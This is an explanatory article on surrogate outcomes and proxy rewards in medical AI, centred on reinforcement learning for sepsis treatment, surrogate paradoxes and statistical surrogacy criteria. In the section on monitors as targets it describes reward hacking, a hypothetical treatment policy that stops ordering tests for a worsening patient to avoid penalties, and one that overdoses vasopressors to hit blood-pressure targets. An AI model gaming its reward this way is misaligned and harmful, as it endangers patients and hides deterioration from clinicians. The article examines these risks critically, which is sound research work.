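# Proxy objectives in medical AI: choosing surrogate outcomes when the true goal is delayed or rare

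## What is a proxy objective in medical AI?

A proxy objective is a measure that developers use to train or evaluate a medical AI system in place of the result they want for patients. A system that recommends treatment should normally help patients live longer or in better health. Those results can take months to appear and rarely depend on a single decision, so developers use measures that hospitals record within hours or days, such as blood pressure, laboratory values, organ failure scores, or whether staff followed a protocol.

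Sepsis treatment is a useful example because researchers have spent about a decade trying to learn it from hospital records. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, intravenous fluids alone no longer keep blood pressure up, so clinicians add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts the hospital mortality of septic shock at over 40%. Clinicians have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, given fluid until it brought no further improvement, and started vasopressors if the shock persisted. The same article notes that a single pressure target does not suit every patient and that the right balance of fluids and vasopressors is still disputed. Clinicians must nevertheless decide every few hours how much of each to give.

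### Learning a treatment policy from records

A *policy* is a rule that maps what is known about a patient to a treatment. "If the pressure is below 65 after two litres of fluid, start a vasopressor" is a simple policy. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn a much more detailed policy from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). Their system, the AI Clinician, uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an algorithm searches for the sequence of decisions with the highest total score.

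The *state* is the description of the patient at the moment of decision. For the AI Clinician, the researchers summarised 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, in four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 types of patient condition. The *action* is what the policy can choose, in this case one of five levels of fluid combined with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions in each block.

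The *reward* is the number that the algorithm receives after an action. The AI Clinician received nothing until the end of a patient's record, and then +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission or −100 if the patient had died. What the algorithm maximises is the expected *total discounted reward*:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward after the first action, r₁ the reward after the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Komorowski and colleagues chose 0.99. At that value, a survival reward of 100 that arrives after eighteen blocks, or three days, still counts for about 83 at the first decision. At 0.9 it would count for about 15. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, draws the practical consequence: values near 1 favour long-term results such as mortality, and values near 0 favour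 short-term ones such as an improvement in physiology. The discount factor can therefore pull a policy towards early signs even when the list of rewards includes survival.

An algorithm learning a board game can try bad moves and see what happens, but it would be unethical to try random vasopressor doses on patients in shock. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes the alternative, batch learning, also called *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the algorithm learns only from decisions that clinicians have already made. The pattern of treatment in those records is the *behaviour policy*. It limits what can be learned, because the records contain no outcomes for treatments that clinicians never gave. The learned policy may still differ considerably from the behaviour policy. In a second set of records, from 128 hospitals,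 patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. Off-policy evaluation uses past records alone to estimate how patients would have fared under such a policy, before anyone treats a patient with it.

### End points, surrogates and proxies

Clinical trials have standard terms to distinguish what matters to a patient from what is convenient to measure. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the joint Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines these terms. A clinical outcome reflects how a person feels, functions or survives. An end point is a precisely defined variable that researchers analyse to answer a particular question. A *clinical end point* is therefore an outcome that matters in itself, together with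 an exact statement of how and when to measure it.

The time at which survival is measured makes a large difference. In the Boston records, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. More than half of the 90-day deaths therefore came after the patient had left intensive care, and a reward for leaving it alive would have counted those patients as successes. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, still prefer the earlier cut-off because they argue that an algorithm should be judged only on what it can control. Penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge may teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. This is reasonable for deaths with unrelated causes, but the earlier cut-off also hides any late harm from the treatment.

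A *surrogate* is a patient measurement that takes the place of a clinical end point. Examples include blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. These measurements matter to the patient only because of what they predict. Under the working group's definition, researchers expect a surrogate to predict clinical benefit or harm, based on epidemiology, earlier treatment trials, disease mechanisms or other scientific evidence. A measurement can be called a surrogate whether that expectation is well founded or poorly founded.

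The term *proxy objective* covers surrogates as well as quantities that do not measure the patient, such as the cost of care, a model's own estimate of risk, or a score for completing a checklist. A clinical end point can also be a proxy. For example, survival to discharge from intensive care matters in itself, but it is a proxy if the aim is survival at 90 days.

### Where a proxy enters

Developers can introduce a proxy in the label a predictor learns, the reward a policy maximises, or the measure they use to judge the finished system.

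A predictor estimates something about a patient and leaves the decision to others. Developers build it by supervised learning, giving an algorithm many past cases, each with the correct answer, called the label. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) explains that some health systems already use predictors to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. But sepsis has to be inferred from the records. To find septic patients, Komorowski and colleagues looked for antibiotic prescriptions and samples sent for culture, together with evidence of organ failure. A predictor trained on that label would learn to predict a mix of serious infection and doctors' suspicion of infection.

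The same difficulty is easier to see in fluid treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes an early model by Celi and colleagues that forecast patients' fluid needs on their second day in intensive care with 77.8% accuracy. Hospitals record how much fluid a patient received, which may differ from how much the patient needed. A model that forecast the recorded amount perfectly would therefore reproduce clinicians' habits, both good and bad.

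When a system learns a policy for choosing treatments, the critical choice is the reward. According to *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), a reward for survival alone optimises survival directly but gives no feedback along the way. Many developers therefore add *intermediate rewards* during the patient's stay, for example when lactate falls or the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score improves. SOFA runs from 0 to 24, where higher is worse, and *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) calls it a proxy for patient health. An error in the reward has more direct consequences than an error in a label because it changes which treatment the system recommends. A clinician who receives a poor risk estimate can still choose the right treatment.

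Finally, a developer may build a system without any of these problems and still judge it by a proxy. Clairyon (2026), a company that sells clinical AI, announced the results of a cluster-randomised trial in two emergency departments, in which language models reviewed patient charts and gave physicians quick feedback. The trial measured compliance with SEP-1, a US quality standard for treating severe sepsis and septic shock. Compliance was 82.9% with the system and 70.1% without it. The company also mentions better patient outcomes in its announcement but gives no figures for deaths or recovery. Better compliance may well have helped patients, but the published percentages cannot show whether it did, because they measure only what staff did.

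Performance estimates from past records can also mislead. Shengpu Tang of Emory University and his colleagues found that most papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own, had misaligned the timing of their data, so that a model sometimes used a later event to predict an earlier one. If the test data have the same misalignment, the scores look excellent despite the error. In the team's simulations, policies with this flaw did not change mortality.

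### Why a good monitor can be a bad target

Clinicians watch blood pressure in septic shock because a falling pressure often means the patient is getting worse. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group uses the term "monitoring biomarker" for a measurement that clinicians repeat to follow a disease. Such a measurement is good enough for monitoring if it usually changes with the patient's condition.

A proxy has to meet a much stricter condition when an algorithm maximises it, because every way the algorithm finds of raising the number has to help the patient. Blood pressure can rise because the infection is receding or because a drug called a vasopressor has narrowed the blood vessels. A nurse who knows which drugs are running can tell these apart. A reward that depends on pressure alone is the same in both cases, and the drug is the quicker way to earn it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues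 (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warned that a system rewarded only for meeting blood pressure targets might cause long-term harm through excessive doses of vasopressors.

Their warning concerned a hypothetical system, but drug research had already produced a real case of the underlying problem. The experimental drug 546C88 blocks the production of nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels. In an early trial, *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor*, clinicians kept patients' mean pressure at 70 mmHg or above with less of the usual vasopressors. The heart pumped less blood and oxygen delivery fell, but the investigators saw no substantive ill effects. In a larger trial of 797 patients in 124 intensive care units, clinicians adjusted the dose to hold pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg. *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind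 study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004) reports that 59% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, against 49% on placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early. The review *Vasopressor Therapy* notes that the drug had its intended effect on blood pressure. The trial shows that treatment could succeed on the pressure target while many more patients died. It is evidence against one drug and does not show that supporting blood pressure is wrong, since the placebo group also received conventional treatment.

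Fluid resuscitation is a second case, in which the proxy and the outcome favour opposite treatments. The FEAST trial in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda compared rapid infusions of fluid, called boluses, with no bolus in 3,141 children who had severe febrile illness and signs of shock. Maitland, George and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation*, found that after one hour shock had resolved in 43% of the children who received boluses and 32% of those who did not. By 48 hours, however, 10.6% and 10.5% of the children in the two bolus groups had died, compared with 7.3% in the group without (*Management of severe paediatric malaria in resource-limited settings*). A policy rewarded for resolving shock at one hour would therefore have learned to give the bolus, even though withholding it led to better survival at 48 hours.

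The children were treated on general wards without mechanical ventilators, and more than half had malaria. The result therefore does not transfer directly to adults in a Boston intensive care unit, but the logic does. Some children whose shock had resolved also died, and the risk of death in that group was about twice as high with boluses as without, although the estimate is imprecise and compatible with no difference.

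A policy can also raise its reward by changing what gets measured. Riachi and colleagues imagine a system that chooses blood tests as well as treatments and loses reward for bad results. It could learn to stop ordering tests for a patient whose infection is worsening. This would be *reward hacking*, in which a system gains proxy reward through behaviour that fails to advance the true goal or works against it. A clinician who only monitors the results has no similar reason to avoid testing.

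Survival may not always be the best reward. Xu and colleagues argue that when an algorithm has limited data and cannot experiment, the best training signal may differ from the standard by which others judge its success. They would reward a return to stable physiology, penalize aggressive treatment, and keep survival for the outside test. This division is sensible as long as the outside test is independent of the proxy. Theirs is only partly independent, because the score they use to choose among candidate rewards combines survival with the share of time that a patient's SOFA score stays close to its starting value. In all these cases, developers observe the true goal too late or too rarely to learn from it easily, and any substitute can differ from it.

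## Why not train a policy directly on survival?

Researchers often train policies directly on survival. The AI Clinician's only reward was survival at 90 days, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* lists rewards of this kind as a widely used baseline. Riachi and colleagues point out that a survival reward is simpler than one built from organ failure scores and less likely to specify the wrong goal.

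An algorithm can learn little from survival outcomes. Deaths may be few or come long after treatment, it is hard to tell which of many decisions affected each outcome, and some patients drop out of the records before anyone knows whether they lived. These problems often occur together, and a larger database solves only some of them.

### Few deaths

Suppose a treatment lowers mortality from 2.0% to 1.8%. For a trial with two equal arms, a standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each arm:

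n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two mortality rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in one trial out of twenty when the treatment does nothing. The value z₂ = 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four in five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The squared sum is about 7.85, so

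n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000 patients per arm.

For a continuous marker such as blood pressure, the formula is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the difference between the arms in standard deviations. With d = 0.1, it gives about 1,570 patients per arm. The marker needs far fewer because every patient contributes an informative measurement, while 98 out of 100 patients in the mortality trial simply survive. That trial would enrol 146,000 people, and its conclusion would depend on a difference of about 146 deaths. The two trials do not answer the same question, however. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in blood pressure might go with a larger fall in mortality, a smaller one or none.

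The marker's advantage disappears when deaths are common. The same one-tenth reduction, from 50% to 45%, can be detected with only about 1,560 patients per arm. For example, *Hydroxyethyl Starch 130/0.4 versus Ringer's Acetate in Severe Sepsis* (Perner, Haase and colleagues, 2012) compared a resuscitation fluid containing starch with a salt solution. According to the trial protocol, *Comparing the effect of hydroxyethyl starch 130/0.4 with balanced crystalloid solution*, 800 patients in total would give 80% power to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in death or end-stage kidney failure at 90 days.

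Deaths become an even smaller share of the data when developers divide each hospital stay into many decisions. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) used the records of 18,472 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,828 died. Divided into hours, the records contained about 2.6 million steps, and only 0.07% of the patient states were deaths. Randomly drawn hours would include very few deaths, so Nanayakkara oversampled patients who had died when training a model of the hourly risk of death.

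### A long delay

Nobody can score a decision on one-year survival until a year has passed, and treatment may have changed by then. Many sepsis policies were learned from a Boston database with records from 2001 to 2012. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) warn in *ICU-Sepsis* that learned policies may perform worse if standards of care change.

For the algorithm, delay means the number of decisions between an action and the reward. The AI Clinician makes a decision every four hours, so three days contain only 18 steps, and a survival reward of 100 at the end counts for about 83 at the start. If a policy with the same discount factor decides every hour, three days contain 72 steps and the reward counts for about 48 at the start. Two weeks before the reward, it counts for about 3 under the hourly policy.

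Developers can raise the discount factor, as Choudhary and colleagues did when they set it to 1 so that survival takes priority over speed of treatment. But a high factor can make value estimates much more variable where the records cover few of the possible treatments, according to *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025). The system in that paper was rewarded at the end for days free of the ventilator. When that reward had a low weight, early decisions received no credit for it unless the discount factor was high. When it had a very high weight, the short-term rewards had little influence.

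### One outcome, many decisions

When a patient dies, doctors usually cannot identify the step that would have saved them. An algorithm has to estimate it from many patients. In a common method, Q-learning, it keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each patient state s, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step in the records, it makes a correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

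Here s′ is the next state, "max" selects the action a′ with the highest estimated value there, and α sets the size of the correction. If survival is the only reward, r is zero at every step except the last, so only the last correction uses a real outcome. Each earlier correction uses the estimate for the following state, so errors in later estimates are passed to earlier ones along with the information about survival. Taking the maximum also tends to select actions whose values are overestimated by chance.

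Xu and colleagues say the basic source of noise is that a robust patient may survive poor care and a severely ill one may die despite good care. Two such patients could have the same recorded state. Suppose the robust patient receives vasopressors too late and lives, for a reward of +100, while the severely ill patient receives them on time and dies, for −100. From these two records, an algorithm would learn that late treatment is better.

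More records would average out this kind of luck, but they would not remove a systematic difference. If doctors tend to give more vasopressors to frail patients and the records do not show frailty, vasopressors will look harmful in a database of any size.

Luck affects a patient's survival much more than any single treatment decision can. In the simulator that Choudhary and colleagues built from about 17,000 sepsis patients, 88% of simulated patients survive under the best possible policy, compared with 78% under either random choice or an imitation of the clinicians. Random choice does this well because the simulator allows only treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. A simulated stay under the best policy contains about eleven decisions, so if each contributed equally to the ten-point gain, each would add about one percentage point to the chance of survival.

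Suppose the same were true of the AI Clinician's Boston patients, 18.9% of whom died within 90 days. A one-percentage-point gain in survival would raise the expected reward by 2, while individual patients' rewards have a standard deviation of about 78. By the formula above, detecting that gain for a single decision would take about 23,600 patients on each option, more than the 17,083 admissions in the whole dataset. Real effects vary in size, and a few critical decisions may change survival by much more than one point. Algorithms can also pool information across similar states. Even so, the calculation shows why most individual recommendations from such a policy rest on weak evidence.

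Choudhary and colleagues also ran five standard algorithms in their simulator with survival as the only reward. They took between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients to converge. The quickest converged at 79% survival, barely above random choice, and the best two reached 86%. These results show that the task is hard even in a simulator, where algorithms can experiment freely. The patient counts do not set a minimum size for a hospital database, because these algorithms learn by trying out treatments rather than from existing records.

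Nanayakkara found a related problem in real records. With rewards only for release or death, the model gave high values even to patients in their last 24 hours of life: on a scale from 0 to 1, the median was above 0.75. The proposed remedy keeps survival as the goal but adds an estimate of h, the risk of death in the next hour given the patient's state and treatment. The policy then maximises the expected value of

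(1 − h₀)(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…

which is the probability of surviving every hour until release from intensive care. With this objective, the values separated dying patients from survivors much more clearly. That makes the model easier to check, but it does not show that the recommended treatments are better. A model can overrate every patient's chances and still rank treatments correctly, and Nanayakkara does not claim that the new policy is superior to the clinicians'. The method also depends on the accuracy of the estimated risk.

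### Patients whose outcome is missing

Patients move away, change hospitals or stop answering letters. Statisticians call these patients *censored*, meaning that the records show they were alive at the last contact but not what happened afterwards. Suppose that after a year, 100 of 1,000 patients are known to have died, 700 are known to be alive and 200 are out of contact. Dropping the missing patients gives a mortality of 12.5%, and counting them as survivors gives 10%. The true figure could be between 10% and 30%. A common correction gives extra weight to patients who stayed in contact and resemble those who did not, but it fails if the missing patients differ in ways that the records do not show.

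Censoring matters little within intensive care, because the hospital knows how each stay ended. Nanayakkara gives this reason for not using existing versions of Q-learning for censored data, which address longer-term problems. However, the study also excluded patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care. In the AI Clinician's Boston records, about a third of hospital deaths happened at that stage. Excluding these patients could hide a policy's harmful effects after discharge from the unit.

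For later outcomes, the best solution is to trace the missing patients. Doig and Simpson (2014), in *Hydroxyethyl starch 130/0.42 for bolus resuscitation in severe sepsis*, report that investigators in the Scandinavian fluid trial determined whether every eligible patient was alive by linking personal identification numbers to a cause-of-death registry. Few developers outside such registry systems can expect follow-up this complete.

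### Death in intensive care, at 90 days or at one year

Xu and colleagues' argument from control is one reason to count only deaths in intensive care. Another is that later deaths from unrelated causes add noise, which can make a difference between treatments harder to see. In the starch trial, for example, 51% of the patients given starch had died at 90 days, against 43% of those given Ringer's acetate, the salt solution (*A Critical Reassessment of the Kidney Risk Caused by Tetrastarch Products*). At one year, *Long-term outcomes in patients with severe sepsis randomised to resuscitation* (2014) found no significant difference. The 95% interval ran from 4% lower relative mortality with starch to 24% higher, so lasting harm remained possible. Starch may also have brought forward some deaths that would have happened within the year anyway. A reward for one-year survival would miss that harm,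 because it scores a death on day 20 the same as a death on day 300.

A short time horizon can miss a treatment's harm altogether. *Systematic review of randomized clinical trials on the use of hydroxyethyl starch* (Wiedermann, 2008) found twelve trials of starch in sepsis, with 1,062 patients. Ten of them followed patients for five days or less, and they most often measured heart, lung and circulatory function. Those ten trials could not have detected a difference in deaths at 90 days.

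In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used data from 47,144 intensive care stays to train one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. They then measured how closely clinicians' doses matched each policy. A closer match with the pain-only policy was associated with slightly higher mortality (a correlation of 0.119), and a closer match with the joint policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). For patients with many other illnesses, the pain-only policy favoured more opioids, while the joint policy reduced them and relied more on the sedative propofol.

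This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Patients who were going to survive may have received different doses because they were less ill, and a policy trained to avoid recorded deaths would learn to imitate those doses even if they had no effect on survival. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this problem and describe their results as associations. They compared counting deaths with ignoring them, but did not compare a 30-day horizon with a shorter one.

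A sensible horizon covers the period in which the treatment could still plausibly cause death, which is months for a fluid suspected of damaging the kidneys. Although the reward has to use a single horizon, the evaluation can use several. The starch trial, for example, also planned to report mortality at 28 days, six months and one year.

### What survival leaves out

A reward of +100 for every survivor gives a full recovery the same value as a life with severe disability. Nanayakkara notes that sepsis survivors have a considerable risk of readmission and a shorter life expectancy. In the starch trial, survivors who had received starch later reported worse vitality, mental health, social function and bodily pain than survivors in the other group (*Quality of life and pruritus in patients with severe sepsis*). This comparison is less reliable than the one for deaths because it includes only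 patients who lived long enough to answer, and more patients had died in the starch group.

A reward based only on survival also leaves out the burden of treatment. A policy that puts a patient through weeks of ventilation and dialysis for a tiny added chance of survival earns more reward than one that withholds them, even if the patient would have refused the treatment.

Developers can add these concerns to the reward, but they must decide how much weight to give each. Romero-Hernández and Camara gave death ten times the weight of pain, with average pain during the stay measured from 0 to 1. Leaving discounting aside, their joint policy would raise the risk of death by up to ten percentage points to replace the worst possible pain with none throughout the stay. Some patients would agree to that exchange and others would find it appalling, so a single set of weights cannot represent both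 groups.

### When a survival reward can work

Training on survival is most realistic when many patients die, most of the deaths come soon after treatment, and the records are large and complete. Learning fewer decisions at once also helps. In a condition that kills almost half of patients, detecting a substantial difference between two fluids given at admission takes hundreds or a few thousand patients. The AI Clinician was also trained on a large database with frequent deaths, but it chose among 25 actions in each of 750 states. Those 18,750 combinations outnumbered the admissions it learned from.

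Choudhary and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out treatments that clinicians rarely gave for a particular patient state. This makes the estimates more reliable, but the policy can no longer select a rare treatment even when it is the best one. In preventive care, where perhaps 2% of patients die over several years and doctors adjust treatment many times, even a very large database may not show which adjustment saved a life.

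## When does improving a surrogate improve the outcome?

When deaths are too rare or happen too late for a model to learn from, developers usually reward it for improving a measurement that changes sooner and correlates with survival. This correlation does not show that a treatment that improves the measurement will also improve survival, because patients with good measurements may have been healthier to begin with.

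Cancer trials often use tumour response, meaning shrinkage during treatment, as a surrogate for survival. Patients who respond live longer than patients who do not, but a drug's effect on response may not closely predict its effect on survival. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide in the medical journal JAMA, describes an analysis of 24 randomised phase 2 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. The correlation between a drug's effect on response and its effect on survival was 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.89. This means that response effects accounted for about a third of the variation in survival effects, though the share could be anywhere from 5% to 79%. Phase 2 trials are usually small, and chance errors in both effects would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Still, a developer who relied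 on the survival difference between responders and non-responders would have expected a much stronger correlation.

### How a drug can improve a surrogate and raise mortality

The worst case is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that predicts a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, call a group of drugs against irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, its most famous case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a drug doubles the share of patients whose arrhythmia is suppressed:

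| | Arrhythmia suppressed | Deaths if suppressed | Deaths if not suppressed | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 40% | 2% | 5% | 3.8% |
| With the drug | 80% | 5% | 15% | 7.0% |

The last column averages the death rates with and without suppression, weighted by the share of patients in each category. Without the drug, mortality is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.8%. With it, mortality is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7.0%. In both rows, patients with suppressed arrhythmia die less often, so a model trained on either group would correctly learn that suppression predicts survival. A developer who knew only the untreated death rates would expect the drug to lower mortality to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%, which is 4.4 percentage points below the actual figure.

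A drug can improve the surrogate and still reduce survival even if it affects survival only through the surrogate, with no toxicity unrelated to heart rhythm. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example, credited to Chen and colleagues, in which 30% of patients cannot survive without arrhythmia suppression and the other 70% nearly always survive either way. The drug lowers the suppression rate in the vulnerable group from 98% to 79% and raises it in the other group from 2% to 99%. Overall suppression rises from 31% to 93%, but survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%, because the improvement is in patients who did not need it. If the records do not show who is vulnerable, nobody can detect this from the surrogate alone.

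Yin and colleagues also worked out how strongly a surrogate must affect the outcome to rule out the paradox, when both are yes-or-no variables and the treatment works only through the surrogate. For the drug in the table, suppression would have to raise survival by more than 59 percentage points, which is not credible because 95% of untreated patients without suppression survive anyway. Their criterion is "almost necessary", which means that when it fails, some combination of hidden patient types fits the same data and produces a paradox. When an outcome is this rare, the data alone can hardly ever guarantee that there is no paradox, so researchers have to rely on further assumptions.

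### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on the measurement is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the outcome. He translated this into conditions that researchers can check. In a simplified form, where S is the surrogate, Y the outcome and Z the treatment, they are

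P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The first line means that once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. The second line requires the surrogate to predict the outcome. Prentice also had to assume that changes in the surrogate do not cancel out, for example by helping some patients exactly as much as they hurt others. His full version uses the death rate at each moment and the surrogate's whole history up to that moment.

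The first condition is hard to meet. Tumour response does not meet it as a surrogate for survival whenever one treatment has life-threatening side effects that another lacks. Prentice also considered "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk is the same whether or not she was screened.

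The condition also applies to the choice of time horizon. Prentice notes that deaths in the first two years can stand in for all deaths if the death rate after two years does not depend on the treatment. By the same reasoning, survival to discharge from intensive care is a valid surrogate for 90-day survival only if treatment in the unit does not affect the death rate after discharge.

To check the criteria, researchers need a trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The drug in the table fails them because, among patients whose arrhythmia is suppressed, 2% die without the drug and 5% die with it. But a trial large enough to show this would also have shown that the drug raises mortality. When the criteria appear to hold, the evidence is weaker, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate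 value.

Treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value may also differ in other ways. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, such as frailty. Comparing patients who happen to have the same blood pressure is therefore not equivalent to setting their blood pressure in an experiment.

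### The proportion of the effect explained

Prentice's condition is either true or false, and few real surrogates satisfy it exactly. Statisticians therefore looked for a measure of how nearly a surrogate meets it. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the *proportion of treatment effect explained* to work by Freedman and colleagues in 1992. It compares the treatment's total effect on the outcome with the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate:

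proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / total effect)

If the surrogate accounts for everything, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion is 100%.

The proportion explained can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. The drug in the table has a total effect of +3.2 percentage points on mortality. Adjusting with the treated patients' suppression rate gives an effect of +4.4 points, so the proportion explained is −38%. Adjusting with the untreated patients' rate gives +7.2 points and a proportion of −125%. If a safer drug prevented 1.2 deaths per 100 patients by suppressing arrhythmia but caused 1.0 death in another way, its total effect would be −0.2 points and its adjusted effect +1.0, so the proportion explained would be 600%.

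The measure also requires a precise estimate of the total effect, which is its denominator. Detecting a fall in mortality from 3.8% to 3.6% would take about 140,000 patients per arm by the previous section's sample-size formula, and a researcher who could run a trial that large would have little need for a surrogate.

### Principal surrogacy

Frangakis and Rubin tried to avoid comparing different kinds of patients by grouping them in a way that treatment cannot change. As Weir and Taylor explain, each patient has two possible surrogate values, one with treatment and one without, although only one ever occurs. Researchers group patients by this pair. A measurement is a *principal surrogate* if, among patients whose surrogate would be the same either way, treatment does not change the distribution of the outcome. Frangakis and Rubin called this requirement causal necessity, meaning that a treatment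 can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate.

This definition does not exclude the paradox. Suppose that the arrhythmia drug never prevents suppression that would have happened without it. The death rates in the earlier table would then fit these three groups:

| Group | Share of patients | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed either way | 40% | 2% | 2% |
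| Suppressed only with the drug | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| Not suppressed either way | 20% | 15% | 15% |

Suppression is a perfect principal surrogate here because the drug has no effect on patients whose arrhythmia it leaves unchanged. Yet it kills 8% of the patients whose arrhythmia it suppresses. The definition restricts which patients the drug can affect but does not require the effect to be beneficial.

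The same trial results fit another explanation. The untreated death rate may be 5% both in patients who are suppressed only with the drug and in patients who are never suppressed. The drug would then triple mortality in the never-suppressed group, from 5% to 15%, and suppression would not be a principal surrogate. Distinguishing between these explanations requires further assumptions, because nobody can observe which untreated patients would have been suppressed with the drug. Even a principal surrogate may predict poorly in a new trial. Frangakis and Rubin made good prediction a separate requirement, and Yin and colleagues cite a counterexample by Pearl and Bareinboim in which a surrogate meets the definition of a principal surrogate but is useless as a predictor.

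### Comparing effects across trials

Researchers with several trials can ask a more practical question: have treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more? This is the *meta-analytic approach*. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ, and fit a line:

βᵢ = a + bαᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. The individual-level R² measures how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients. In the checkpoint inhibitor trials, response was associated with survival in individual patients, but effects on response only moderately predicted effects on survival. Weir and Taylor quote a warning against relying on individual-level association alone, from guidance for NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National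 Health Service in England. Germany's equivalent body, IQWiG, uses fixed cut-offs for these measures, though Weir and Taylor add that context must matter too.

A high R² does not show how large an improvement in the surrogate must be to predict a better outcome. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict some benefit on the outcome at a stated confidence level. Suppose that, in past trials of arrhythmia drugs, each extra percentage point of arrhythmia suppression was associated with a 0.03-point reduction in mortality, and that the 95% prediction interval for a new trial extended 0.9 points either side of the predicted reduction. The threshold is then 0.9 / 0.03 = 30 points. A drug that raised suppression by 20 points would have a predicted mortality reduction of 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.5, so it could still increase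 mortality.

The drug in the table raises suppression by 40 points. It passes the threshold and is predicted to prevent 1.2 deaths per 100 patients, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.1, but the actual result is 3.2 more deaths per 100. The calculation is correct for drugs like the ones in the past trials, but this drug has a toxic effect that those drugs lacked.

The prediction interval is essential here. A confidence interval shows how accurately researchers know the average relationship, while a prediction interval also includes the variation from one trial to the next. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, recommend prediction intervals for this reason. They summarise each trial by δ, the difference between the treatment's effects on the outcome and on the surrogate, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The two intervals around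 the average difference μ are

confidence interval: μ ± q × s

prediction interval: μ ± q × √(s² + τ²)

where s is the standard error of the average, τ is the standard deviation between trials, and q depends on the number of trials. With ten trials, q is 2.26. If μ is 0, s is 0.02 and τ is 0.06, the confidence interval is ±0.05 and the prediction interval is ±0.14. If researchers will accept a difference of up to 0.1, the surrogate looks good on average but could easily fail in the next trial.

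Hughes and colleagues designed their method for studies with thousands of candidate markers and applied it to gene activity after influenza vaccination. They tried to predict the antibody response, which is itself a surrogate for protection against influenza. If a set of genes passed the test, researchers would still need evidence linking the antibody response to infection.

The main practical limit of the meta-analytic approach is the number of trials. Each trial contributes one point to the line, however many patients it enrolled. An intensive care database with 17,000 admissions contributes none, because clinicians chose the treatments instead of randomising them, so the data give no unbiased estimate of αᵢ or βᵢ.

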